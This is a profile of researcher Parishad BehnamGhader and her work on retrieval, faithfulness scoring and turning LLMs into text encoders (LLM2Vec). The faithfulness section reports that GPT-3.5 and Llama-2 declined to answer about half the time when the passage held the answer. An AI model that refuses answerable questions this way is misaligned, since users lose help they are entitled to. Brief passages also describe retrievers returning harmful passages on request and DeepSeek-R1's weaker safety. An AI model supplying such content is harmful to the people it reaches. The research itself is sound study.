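# Parishad BehnamGhader: research on retrieval, text embeddings and retriever safety

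## Education, positions and collaborators

Parishad BehnamGhader is a computer scientist who studies how machines search through text and what language models do with the text they are given. She is a doctoral student at McGill University in Montreal and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where Siva Reddy supervises her. Her home page described her as a PhD student in February 2026, and *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) listed her at McGill and Mila in October 2026. Her home page gives her interests as retrieval-augmented generation, text representation with large language models, and adaptation.

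### Embeddings, retrieval and safety training

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It generates text by predicting one token after another. Search instead requires a way to tell that two texts are about the same thing even when they share few words. This is usually done with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The model that turns a text into an embedding is called a text encoder. Embeddings are also useful for sorting and grouping documents, as BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) point out in a company blog post that introduced their method *LLM2Vec*.

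A retriever is a model that scores the passages in a collection against a query and returns the best matches. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the encoder turns a question about how to descale a kettle into (1, 0). The collection holds two passages, one on removing limescale at (0.9, 0.1) and one on the history of tea at (0.2, 0.8). The retriever scores each passage by its inner product with the question, multiplying the two embeddings position by position and adding the products. The limescale passage scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9 and the tea passage scores 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the retriever returns the limescale passage. Many systems first rescale every embedding to the same length so that a passage can't score higher just because its numbers are larger. Here, rescaling changes the scores to about 0.99 and 0.24 but doesn't change their order.

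Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is just as simple. The hard part is the encoder. If the encoder had put the limescale passage at (0.1, 0.9), the retriever would have returned the passage on the history of tea.

Mila lists two papers by BehnamGhader, from 2023 and 2024, on how well language models use retrieved passages. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever looks up passages for a question and an LLM uses them to answer it. This lets the LLM use facts that its training data lacked. The retriever may return the wrong passage, or the LLM may get the right one and still write something the passage does not support. Researchers call an answer faithful to the degree that it says only what the supplied passages support.

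BehnamGhader worked with Nicholas Meade and Reddy on a 2025 paper about malicious retrieval, which the ACL Anthology lists on its page *Parishad BehnamGhader*. The paper studies the problem of retrievers finding harmful passages on request. An LLM with safety training will typically refuse to give bomb-making instructions, but the inner product used to score passages includes no refusal step. The score is high whenever query and passage match, even if the subject is dangerous, and a RAG system then gives the matching passage straight to the LLM.

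### From Tehran to Montreal

BehnamGhader earned a B.Sc. in software engineering (2014–2018) and an M.Sc. in artificial intelligence (2018–2021) at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Mahdieh Soleymani Baghshah supervised both theses. The bachelor's thesis used sentiment analysis to predict how people would rate product features, and the master's thesis was titled "Graph-based Word Embedding using Deep Neural Networks". From October 2018 to February 2021, BehnamGhader also worked as a researcher in Sharif's Machine Learning Laboratory, and she spent the summer of 2020 as a research intern at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Kaiserslautern, Germany.

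She joined Reddy's group at McGill and Mila in January 2022 as a master's student, although she already held a master's degree, and moved to the PhD track in January 2024. From May to September 2024, she was a machine learning research intern at Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, under Siqi Liu and Eric Jiawei He.

Her CV lists several fellowships and scholarships. McGill awarded her the BMO Responsible AI Fellowship (25,000 Canadian dollars) in 2023, as well as two fellowships of 5,000 dollars each, the Kharusi Family Science Fellowship in 2022 and the J.W. McConnell Memorial Fellowship in 2024. Mila gave her its Women in AI Excellence Scholarship twice, first for master's students in 2023–2024 (10,000 dollars) and then for PhD students in 2024–2026 (24,000 dollars). She also received an RBC Borealis Fellowship of 10,000 dollars in 2025.

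Sources disagree about her position at ServiceNow, a business-software company with a research group in Montreal. The company's April 2024 blog post about the LLM2Vec paper calls her "Research Scientist, ServiceNow". This is probably a mistake, because the paper lists only McGill and Mila as her affiliations, and her own CV includes no job at the company. ServiceNow's *Parishad BehnamGhader*, an author page on the same website as the post, lists her as a visiting researcher and a PhD student. ServiceNow AI Research's *Parishad BehnamGhader* also lists her as a visiting researcher, in a team named Frontier AI Research. The post gives the title of research scientist to Marius Mosbach too, though he had started as a postdoc at McGill the month before, which may be further evidence of a mistake.

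*LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) lists her at McGill, Mila and ServiceNow Research. *AgentHorizon* mentions ServiceNow only in a footnote to her name, "Work done while at ServiceNow Research", which suggests that her visit was over by October 2026. The evidence is thin, because Reddy's name has the same footnote and ServiceNow's *Siva Reddy* presents him as a research scientist at the company.

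### Early work on BERT

Her first two papers concern BERT, a Google language model that predates today's LLMs and is trained to predict a hidden word in a sentence from the words on both sides. The linguist Allyson Ettinger had found that BERT's top prediction was sometimes nearly right while its next few contradicted one another. In *MG-BERT*, BehnamGhader, Zakerinia and Soleymani Baghshah (2021) tried to improve the predictions with information that a single sentence does not contain.

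They built a graph over BERT's whole vocabulary, with three kinds of link between words. The first came from WN18, a set of facts about words drawn from the lexical database WordNet. The second joined words that appear within 20 tokens of each other more often than chance would predict, and the third joined words that are characteristic of the same documents. A graph network then combined each word's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, with those of its neighbours. This step gives a word the same new embedding in every sentence, so they added an attention mechanism over the sentence to adjust the embedding to its context. They fed the result into BERT's ordinary layers.

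On CoLA, a dataset of sentences for testing grammaticality judgements, the model's first guess was right for 71.72% of the hidden words, against 68.50% for plain BERT fine-tuned on the same text. The gain is about twice the reported spread in BERT's score (±1.49). On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, accuracy rose from 80.48% to 83.07%. On the Brown corpus, a broad sample of American English, the method made almost no difference (58.38% against 58.31%). It is also unclear from the experiments which kinds of link produce the gain. In a simpler version of the model without the attention step, WordNet links alone reached 70.51% on CoLA and all three kinds together reached 70.94%, a difference well within that spread.

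She wrote the second paper, *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (BehnamGhader and Milios, 2022), in Montreal for a NeurIPS workshop. Her co-author Aristides Milios was then a master's student of Reddy's and, according to McGill NLP's *People*, went on to a PhD at Polytechnique Montréal. They compared an English, a Greek and a Persian BERT model. They wrote sentence templates with one slot for a group, such as women, Muslims or Americans, and another for a description, such as a profession or a negative adjective, and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed when only the group changed.

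BERT gives probabilities for hidden words but has no direct way to score a whole sentence. The authors therefore hid each word in turn and multiplied together the probabilities that the model gave to the true words. This product is called the pseudo-likelihood. Greek adjectives change with gender, so swapping "men" for "women" makes other words in the sentence ungrammatical. The authors devised a small templating language that adjusts those words as well. Their summary score is the variance, across groups, of the logarithm of the sentence's probability, averaged over templates and descriptions. A model whose probabilities did not depend on the group would score zero.

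The models differed most on religion, where the Persian model scored 20.25, the Greek 17.14 and the English 4.19. The Persian model also scored highest on ethnicity, at 10.44, followed by the Greek at 6.36 and the English at 4.28. But on gender the Greek model scored highest, at 6.46, while the English (0.63) and the Persian (0.48) scored close to zero.

BehnamGhader and Milios suggest that the Greek and Persian models score higher because their training text included forum and social-media writing, while the English model was trained on books and Wikipedia. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the comparison can't confirm it because the three models differ in both language and training corpus. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the Persian model has the lowest gender score of the three.

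The paper's more durable finding is that such measurements shift easily. The Persian model linked negative adjectives to "Americans" but not to "people from the United States", perhaps because Iranian media use "Americans" to mean the US government. The English and Greek models linked Ukrainians with violence. The authors suspect that war reporting caused this, and their method cannot distinguish a group that commits violence from one that suffers it. They conclude that such tests depend heavily on the language and require knowledge of its culture.

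### The people she works with

Reddy has been a co-author on nearly everything she has published since. He is an assistant professor in McGill's School of Computer Science and its Department of Linguistics, and he finished a postdoc at Stanford in September 2019, according to his Mila page. His CIFAR page says he was appointed to a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a position in Canada's national AI strategy, in 2020 and renewed in 2025. In a profile for IIIT-Hyderabad, where he was once a student, he describes his work as building better LLMs, "from their architecture to their safety". The profile also mentions his 2026 Sloan Research Fellowship. His students may well have come to visit ServiceNow through his post there, though none of them has said so.

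After Reddy, her most frequent co-author is Vaibhav Adlakha, who came to McGill in September 2020 after a degree in mathematics and computing at the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati. Adlakha's stated research focus, improving text representations for RAG, is very close to hers. The two are equal first authors of *LLM2Vec* and *LLM2Vec-Gen*, which turn text-generating models into text encoders. The Conference on Language Modeling accepted the papers in 2024 and 2026, respectively. Adlakha also led the 2024 study of how well models answer questions from retrieved passages, with BehnamGhader, Meade and Xing Han Lù credited as core contributors. Mila still listed Adlakha as a PhD student in 2026.

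Nicholas Meade's interests are closer to safety. He began at McGill in 2020, moved from the master's programme to the PhD in autumn 2022, and did two internships at Amazon Alexa AI that year. A short biography on Underline's page *Nicholas Meade* describes his research as analysing and reducing social bias and toxicity in language systems, especially dialogue systems. He and BehnamGhader worked together on the 2024 study and on the 2025 paper on malicious retrieval, which combined her knowledge of retrievers with his knowledge of harmful output.

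Marius Mosbach joined the group as a postdoc in March 2024, after a PhD at Saarland University in Germany on how language models represent what they learn. Mosbach is a co-author of LLM2Vec and *LLM2Vec-Gen*. Mosbach, Adlakha and Reddy also wrote a 2025 paper with two others, without BehnamGhader, on how synthetic training data affects text encoders. It is listed on ServiceNow AI Research's page *Marius Mosbach*.

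All four appear with her on a paper that is more the lab's work than any one member's. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) led a team of 17 authors in a study of DeepSeek-R1, an LLM that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The team could examine this chain directly because users can read it. They found that more reasoning helps up to a point, after which it can make answers worse, and that the model tends to return to ways of framing a problem that it has already tried. The model was also markedly weaker on safety than its non-reasoning counterpart. BehnamGhader is one of the other 15 authors, so it would be a mistake to attribute the safety findings to her in particular.

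In 2026 she joined two more team projects, both of which built tests. *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) covers questions about photographs that need outside knowledge, such as whether the car in the picture is sold in South America. Hanseok Oh, the first author, began the work as an intern at Mila. The team annotated 1,149 examples to test separately whether a system finds the right object in the picture, names it correctly, and then retrieves and uses the right facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 got the name wrong about 40% of the time. Yet giving it the correct name fixed only 20.9% of its wrong answers, so most of its errors came from failing to find or use the right facts. Cropping the photograph to the object before searching for similar images raised GPT-5's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points.

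*AgentHorizon* is further from her usual subject. It tests whether an AI model can judge from screenshots and the actions taken if a computer task was done properly. Lù and colleagues had people record themselves carrying out pairs of nearly identical instructions, for a total of 166 hours, and then swapped the instructions within each pair so that the recordings showed competent work that didn't match the instruction. On the harder part of the test, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, averaged 80.9% over the two kinds of item. It rejected 90.0% of the mismatched recordings but accepted only 71.8% of the correctly matched ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole recording at once, accepted 93.8% of the correctly matched recordings but rejected only 61.5% of the mismatched ones.

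## How well language models use retrieved text

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the retriever may have missed a passage that the answer depends on, or the LLM may have misused passages that were good enough. In her first paper on the subject, BehnamGhader tried to distinguish these failures. Her next paper, with Adlakha as lead author, was about how to score the answers. The models in both papers and their scores are long out of date, but researchers in 2026 are still studying the same questions with newer models.

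### Retriever errors and reader errors

In *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) based their main test on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions that can only be answered by combining several statements. Each question comes with up to 25 statements, of which up to 12 are needed for the answer. The rest are distractors, and most of them mention something in the question without helping to answer it. The dataset marks the necessary statements, so the researchers could test the retriever separately from the reader, the LLM that reads the retrieved statements.

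In one example, the question is what type of body Phobos is. The answer, a moon, comes from three statements: Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a kind of planet, and moons orbit planets. A retriever that ranks statements by their similarity to the question will easily find "Phobos orbits Mars". It may also return a useless statement about the origin of the name, because that statement mentions Phobos too. But it is likely to miss "Moons orbit planets", which shares no words with the question. That statement looks relevant only to someone who already knows that Phobos orbits a planet, and the retriever compares each statement with the question alone.

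Each retriever was given the exact number of statements to return and scored on their overlap with the necessary ones. Contriever did best, with 47% accuracy. DPR, which was widely used at the time, reached only about 15%.

They then tested the readers without a retriever. When a single statement was enough to answer the question ("Phobos is a kind of moon"), a reader mostly just had to repeat it. Every model did much worse when it had to combine statements, even though it was given all the ones it needed. REALM, for example, was given the statements that Andy lives in the southern hemisphere and that August falls in winter there. Asked which season Andy experiences in August, it answered "in southern hemisphere". REALM scores each statement separately, so it tends to take its answer from one of the first few.

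Google's Flan-T5 was the best at combining statements. Its score fell by 8.7% when the distractors were added to the necessary statements, and by 28.6% when it was given five statements chosen by Contriever instead.

To test whether the retriever or the language model caused more of the failures, BehnamGhader and colleagues had Contriever return exactly as many statements as each of 340 questions required. It missed at least one necessary statement for 290 of them, or 85%. Flan-T5 answered 19% of those 290 correctly, compared with 34% of the 50 for which Contriever found every necessary statement. They conclude that the failures are due more to the retriever.

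Their counts don't quite support that. Flan-T5 got 269 of the 340 questions wrong. If perfect retrieval had raised its success rate to 34% on all 340, it would still have got about 224 wrong, which is only about one error in six fixed. The true share may be even smaller, because the 50 questions that Contriever handled perfectly may have been easier. The retriever failed very often, but Flan-T5 was too weak a reader to benefit much from a better one.

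Larger readers did better. Flan-T5-xxl, with 11 billion parameters, scored 51.8 out of 100 when it had to combine statements and 59.7 when given the single sufficient statement. BehnamGhader and colleagues also tried retrieving in several steps, with a method called Demonstrate-Search-Predict. The LLM writes a smaller question, reads what the retriever returns, and uses that text to write the next question. In principle this solves the Phobos problem, since a model that has read "Phobos orbits Mars" can go on to search for Mars. The method helped GPT-3.5, though not enough to beat Flan-T5-xxl with one-step retrieval, and it made Flan-T5-xxl worse. When asked which characteristic of a cheetah is learned rather than inherited, Flan-T5-xxl twice repeated the question as its search query.

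The design has two obvious limits. The authors kept the models in the main comparison to between 220 and 270 million parameters so that differences in size would not distort it, so the results provide little evidence about large models. They also gave every question its own small set of statements, which made the experiment well controlled, but a real retriever has to search through millions of passages.

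The scoring also penalized correct answers. The researchers read 50 of Flan-T5's answers to questions that came with the sufficient statement. The model had ignored the statement in 18% of them, but another 32% were correct and had scored badly only because they were longer than the expected answer or worded differently.

### Scoring correctness and faithfulness

Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues took up this scoring problem in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023; journal version 2024). Question-answering datasets usually supply a short reference answer. Exact match scores a response 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 is more forgiving. It is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference and recall is the share of the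 reference's words that appear in the response.

Suppose someone asks where the band One Direction are from, the reference answer is "London, England", and a model responds "One Direction are from London, England". Exact match scores this response 0. Two of its six words are in the reference, so precision is 2/6. Both words of the reference are in the response, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.5, so the model loses half the score by answering in a full sentence.

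Graduate students judged 1,200 responses from four models and found 961 of them correct. Exact match accepted only 22% of those 961. Recall had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the students' judgments, compared with 0.47 for F1 and 0.27 for exact match. GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.67, but the researchers considered it too expensive for large tests and possibly biased.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, a small model called FiD that had been fine-tuned for the task scored 46.6 on exact match, while GPT-3.5 scored 1.4. On recall, GPT-3.5 scored 58.0 and FiD scored 54.5. But recall favors long responses, which have more chances to include the right words. It also ignores negation, so "One Direction are not from London, England" would get full marks. The authors acknowledge this but reply that models tend to answer in the affirmative.

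A correct answer can still be unfaithful. GPT-3.5's full response to the One Direction question also mentioned Mullingar, which was correct but not in the passage it was given. To measure faithfulness, Adlakha and colleagues proposed K-Precision, the share of the response's words that appear in the supplied passage. They collected 600 more human judgments, for a total of 1,800. After they removed cases with an irrelevant passage, 85.3% of the remaining responses were fully supported. The correlation with these judgments was 0.50 for K-Precision and 0.55 for GPT-4, so neither is a very reliable guide to faithfulness.

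The authors also tested whether models know when not to answer. They told each model to respond "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer, and then gave it either an irrelevant passage or the correct one. These are the results on Natural Questions, in percent:

| Model | K-Precision | "I don't know" with an irrelevant passage | "I don't know" with the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
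| Flan-T5 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 24.8 |
| Alpaca | 69.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 98.4 | 47.4 |
| Llama-2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 57.8 |

Alpaca never declined to answer. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 almost always declined when they should have, but they also declined about half the time when the provided text contained the answer. With passages from a real retriever, the added instruction also lowered GPT-3.5's recall on Natural Questions from 58.0 to 34.1. Its K-Precision rose from 81.5 to 96.3, partly because "I don't know" counted as a faithful answer in that test.

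BehnamGhader and colleagues see a trade-off between correctness and faithfulness, since GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 beat Flan-T5 on recall (correctness) but score lower on K-Precision (faithfulness). Some of the gap is probably due to style, because a model that writes full sentences needs connecting words that may not be in the passage, and K-Precision counts them as unsupported. K-Precision also rewards copying. A system that pasted in the whole passage would get perfect K-Precision, and perfect recall whenever the passage contained the reference answer. The researchers point out that such a system would fail the test with irrelevant passages, which is a good reason to report all three measures together.

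### Faithfulness in newer models

Newer tests often use LLM judges instead of counting words. In Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), models answer requests about a document of up to 32,000 tokens, using only that document. Two LLMs check each response and accept it only if the document supports every claim that needs support. To keep models from doing well by saying very little, they also reject responses that are too vague to be useful.

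Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest faithfulness score, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%. Newer models have since replaced these, but they are not necessarily more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro was far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering questions with web search (83.8% against 63.9%) but scored lower on faithfulness, at 69.0%.

The judges' ratings also often differ from people's. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which were positive. The two judges matched the human ratings on 76% and 72% of the responses, so a judge that approved everything would have matched more often. Cheng and colleagues chose them using a different measure, which gives equal weight to catching unsupported responses.

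Web search reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. *HalluHard* (2026) covers 950 conversations on law, research, medicine and coding, and checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it.

Some tests define faithfulness more strictly. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public-health questions, the best model met the faithfulness criterion in only 64% of its answers. Answers that failed typically added guidance from the retrieved passages that the question did not call for. K-Precision would not penalize this, because the extra words come from the passages.

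### Finding the evidence and reasoning over it

Strong models have become much better at reasoning over text they are given. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines 830 very hard questions with a fixed set of about 100,000 documents, which removes the main artificial feature of the 2022 experiment, its small sets of statements. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the evidence. When it had to search, it answered 35.4% correctly with a modern embedding retriever and 14.6% with BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the query. These figures are not comparable with Flan-T5's 34%, but finding the evidence was clearly the harder part of this test.

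Searching in several steps is now the normal way to answer such questions, though in 2022 only GPT-3.5 could make use of it. An LLM agent writes a query, reads the results and decides what to search for next. This adds a third possible point of failure, since a good retriever can't help if the agent never searches for the right thing.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern counterpart to the 2022 experiment in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, giving six open-weight models the same retriever and documents. For five of the models, 51.6% to 64.1% of errors came from never finding a document containing the answer. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, more often found one and still answered wrongly. On questions where only some agents found such a document, those that did were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%.

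On average, each agent found between 52.0% and 78.7% of these documents. All the agents used the same retriever, so Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' queries. Their method probably understates search failures, because it counts an error as a reading failure if the agent found even one of the documents it needed.

A strong agent can make up for a simple retriever. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) paired GPT-5.5 with a carefully tuned BM25 retriever, and the system answered 83.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. They report that the searches found 94.7% of the evidence, but this includes documents far down rankings of up to 1,000 results. GPT-5.5 received excerpts from 73.6% of the evidence.

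Other recent work still finds many reading errors. In *DetouR* (2026), a reader that received only the necessary pages scored 48.8 and 57.3 on two collections of multi-step questions. These are exact-match scores, but exact match rejected most of the correct answers in the study by Adlakha and colleagues, so the true figures may be much higher. *SupportChain* (2026) tested small readers and found that, on two of its three datasets, most wrong answers came when the reader had all the necessary passages.

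Better search can also expose a weakness in how the model uses what it finds. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, a running checklist of unanswered sub-questions, without changing the retriever. On 1,000 multi-step questions, the number of wrong answers attributed to missing evidence fell from 382 to 234, but the total number of wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. The agent now more often marked a sub-question as answered before it had enough evidence, or gave up. Part of this shift comes from how the researchers labelled errors. They could see premature decisions in the checklist and classed them as reasoning errors even when a passage was missing. When an agent without a checklist makes the same mistake, it counts as a failure to find the evidence.

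## Turning language models into text encoders

In BehnamGhader's 2022 experiment, the retriever usually missed information the answer depended on. One way to improve a retriever is to build it on a stronger language model. For years, developers built most text encoders on BERT and similar models, while LLMs that generate text improved much faster. BehnamGhader and Adlakha's two methods start from those LLMs. *LLM2Vec* retrains the LLM to use context from both directions. *LLM2Vec-Gen* leaves the LLM unchanged and embeds the answer it would give to a query rather than the query itself.

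In an April 2024 interview for TechTalks' *How to turn any LLM into an embedding model*, BehnamGhader said one reason for the earlier project was "the need for a powerful instruction-following text encoder", for instance in retrieval. She said the few existing papers mostly relied on supervised training, and her team wanted a simple recipe that would work on any text-generating LLM, with or without labelled data.

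### Why a text generator makes weak embeddings

An LLM computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for each token in its input and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's representation. LLMs that generate text use causal attention, in which a mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. Training requires this mask because without it the model could copy the next token from its input instead of learning to predict it.

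The causal mask hides information that would be useful for embeddings. Suppose one sentence starts "The cat often sits by the window" and goes on to say that the cat dreams of chasing birds. Another starts the same way but says that the cat is too lazy to dream of chasing anything. With causal attention, the tokens of the shared opening have the same representations in both sentences, because later tokens can't affect them. If an encoder averages all the token representations to get an embedding, the two sentences will look more alike than they are.

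The last token's representation can reflect the whole text, so many encoders use it alone, but this works badly without further training. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 15 datasets from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of tasks for comparing text encoders. It scored 22.12 with the last token and 43.00 with a plain average over all tokens. Another workaround, Echo embeddings, feeds the text in twice and averages only over the second copy, whose tokens can attend to the entire first copy. This doubles the length of the input, and a full MTEB run with Llama-2-7B took about 63 hours with Echo and 42 with LLM2Vec.

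### The LLM2Vec recipe

LLM2Vec first removes the LLM's causal attention mask, so that every token can attend to every other. Because the LLM was trained without access to later tokens, it needs some further training to use them.

For this, the researchers hide some tokens and train the model to fill them in. For example, an underscore might replace "meadow" in the sentence "The meadow beside the river flooded". With causal attention, the model could use only "The", and almost any noun could follow. With the causal mask removed, it can also use "river" and "flooded", which make "meadow" much more likely than, say, "violin".

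BERT predicts a hidden word from the representation at the word's own position. LLM2Vec instead predicts token i from the representation at position i−1. For example, if "meadow" is hidden in the phrase "The meadow", LLM2Vec predicts it from the representation of "The". An LLM always predicts the next token from the current position, so this choice keeps the new training as close as possible to what the model already does.

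The model can now use context on both sides of a token, but it has had no training in representing a whole sentence as one embedding. The last step therefore applies SimCSE, a form of contrastive learning, which pulls embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. This usually requires a supply of matching pairs. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, found that a sentence can be paired with itself. They pass it through the model twice with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's internal values during training. The two passes give slightly different embeddings, h_i and h_i′. For sentence i in a batch, the loss is

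ℓ_i = −log [ exp(sim(h_i, h_i′) / τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h_i, h_j′) / τ) ]

The sum runs over every sentence j in the batch, including i itself. The function sim is cosine similarity, the inner product of two embeddings after rescaling them to length 1. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how heavily the loss penalizes other sentences whose embeddings are close to that of sentence i.

For example, let τ be 0.1 and let the batch contain three sentences. If a sentence has a similarity of 0.9 with its own second version and 0.5 and 0.3 with the other two sentences, the loss is about 0.02. If the similarity of 0.5 were 0.85 instead, the loss would be about 0.48, and training would push that pair of sentences apart.

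The method depends on the two passes being different. When Gao and colleagues used the same dropout pattern for both, BERT's score on a sentence-similarity test fell from 82.5 to 43.6. Creating the pair by deleting a word also worked less well than dropout, scoring 75.9. For LLMs, BehnamGhader and colleagues raised the dropout rate from the usual 10% to 30%.

The conversion takes little compute. The researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and ran each of the two training stages for 1,000 steps. For the 7B and 8B models, the masked-token stage took about 100 minutes on one A100 GPU and SimCSE took another 3 hours. All the training text came from English Wikipedia, which was presumably already in the LLMs' pretraining data, so the gains are unlikely to come from new knowledge.

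### What each step contributes

The 2024 paper used the original English version of MTEB, which has 56 datasets for tasks such as retrieval, clustering and judging sentence similarity. These are the average scores without any labelled training data:

| Model | Causal attention | Mask removed, no training | After masked-token training | After SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 35.05 | – | 41.43 | 49.42 |
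| Llama-2-7B | 44.54 | – | 45.70 | 55.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.46 | 46.86 | 49.43 | 56.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.98 | 30.56 | 48.84 | 56.23 |

Mistral-7B's 56.80 was a record for encoders trained without labels. BERT with SimCSE scored 45.45.

SimCSE accounts for much of the improvement. On the 15-dataset subset, it raised Mistral-7B from 44.01 to 53.95 with the causal mask kept, and the full recipe reached 60.50. The value of masked-token training depends heavily on the model. Llama-2-7B scored 58.97 with the full recipe but only 44.13 when the researchers removed the mask and applied SimCSE without masked-token training. Mistral-7B scored almost the same without masked-token training (60.29) as with it (60.50).

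Mistral-7B was also the exception when the researchers removed the mask without any training. Llama-3-8B's score fell by more than 13 points, as one would expect, but Mistral-7B's improved. To find out why, they ran a Wikipedia paragraph through several models with and without the mask and compared the representations. These differed greatly in almost every layer of Sheared-LLaMA and Llama-2-7B but stayed nearly the same in Mistral-7B.

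BehnamGhader and colleagues speculate that Mistral's developers used some form of bidirectional attention for at least part of the model's training, such as prefix language modelling, in which the tokens in a text's opening can attend to one another in both directions while the model learns to predict the rest. They found the same pattern in two other versions of Mistral-7B, which makes the explanation more plausible, but it is still a guess because they inferred it only from the models' behaviour.

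The conversion matters much less with labelled data. The team also trained the models on about 1.5 million public examples of matching texts, along with hard negatives, which are texts that look relevant but aren't. Llama-3-8B then scored 65.01 with LLM2Vec's masked-token training and 63.87 with ordinary causal attention. The gap between the two, more than 12 points without labels, shrank to about 1. Adding SimCSE before the supervised training lowered the score slightly, to 64.90, although it helped the models learn faster.

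The score of 65.01 was the best among models trained only on public data as of May 2024. Models trained on private data had already scored higher. SFR-Embedding-Mistral led the leaderboard in March 2024 with 67.56, and NVIDIA later reported 69.32 for NV-Embed on the same 56 tasks.

BehnamGhader told TechTalks that she was especially excited about languages with too little text to train an encoder from scratch. The paper's experiments covered only English, so they don't directly show that the recipe works for those languages. The converted models also need more storage for their embeddings. Mistral-7B's embeddings have 4,096 numbers and BERT's have 768, so an index of the same documents takes more than five times the space.

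### Embedding the answer

LLM2Vec still represents the content of the query, which may be quite different from that of the passage someone needs, as with the linking statement about moons that similarity search tends to miss. An older method, HyDE, addresses this by having an LLM write several possible answers and averaging their embeddings with the query's, but it has to generate text for every search. In *LLM2Vec-Gen*, BehnamGhader and colleagues trained models to produce an embedding of the answer without writing the answer.

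They took 160,000 questions from Tulu, a public dataset of instructions, and had the LLM answer each one. A teacher encoder, the same LLM converted with unsupervised LLM2Vec, turned each answer r into an embedding e. They then added ten new tokens to the end of each question. As the LLM processes the question, the tokens' representations take in information from it, and small added networks turn the final representations into an embedding ê. The LLM stays frozen, and training changes only the ten tokens and the added networks, which total 13 million parameters for the 4B model.

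The loss has two parts, L = L_align + L_recon:

L_align = ‖e − ê‖²

L_recon = −Σ_j log P(r_j | p_1, …, p_10, r_<j)

The alignment loss is the squared distance between the teacher's embedding of the answer and the embedding the new model computes from the question alone. For the reconstruction loss, another small network converts the representations of the ten tokens into inputs p_1 to p_10, which go back into the LLM in place of text. The LLM must then predict each answer token r_j from these inputs and the preceding answer tokens, r_<j. The loss is high when the LLM gives the true tokens low probabilities, so the ten inputs have to carry the content of an answer that may be hundreds of tokens long.

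During a search, the system runs the LLM once over the query and the ten tokens, without generating text. For a question about where polar bears live, the added tokens' representations were close to those of "Arctic", "ice" and "snow", none of which were in the question. Similarly, the embedding of a harmful request is close to that of a refusal, and this reduced harmful retrieval in the researchers' tests.

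### Gains in clustering and reasoning, less in ordinary retrieval

Qwen-3-8B scored 56.8 on MTEB with unsupervised LLM2Vec, 61.9 with *LLM2Vec-Gen* and 65.7 with supervised LLM2Vec. These figures come from the second English version of the benchmark, which has 41 tasks, so they are not comparable with those in the 2024 paper, even though Mistral-7B also scored 56.8 there.

BehnamGhader and colleagues write that the method closes over 60% of the gap to supervised methods. By their own scores, it closes about 57% of the gap to supervised LLM2Vec for Qwen-3-8B and just under half for the 1.7B and 4B models.

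Very little of the gain is in retrieval. Qwen-3-8B's clustering score rose from 40.6 to 49.8, above the supervised model's 48.4. Its retrieval score rose only from 42.7 to 43.3, while the supervised model reached 55.2. Labelled data would help anyone building a RAG system far more than the new method.

Qwen-3-4B got slightly worse at retrieval, with its score falling from 41.1 to 39.8. Because the embeddings can be turned back into text, the researchers could look for the reason. One test question was about the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas. The 4B model's embedding decoded into a statement about the University of Florida's mascot. It kept the general subject, university sports, but lost the detail that identifies the right document. The researchers suggest that embeddings of answers may not capture the exact wording that matters in ordinary retrieval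 tests.

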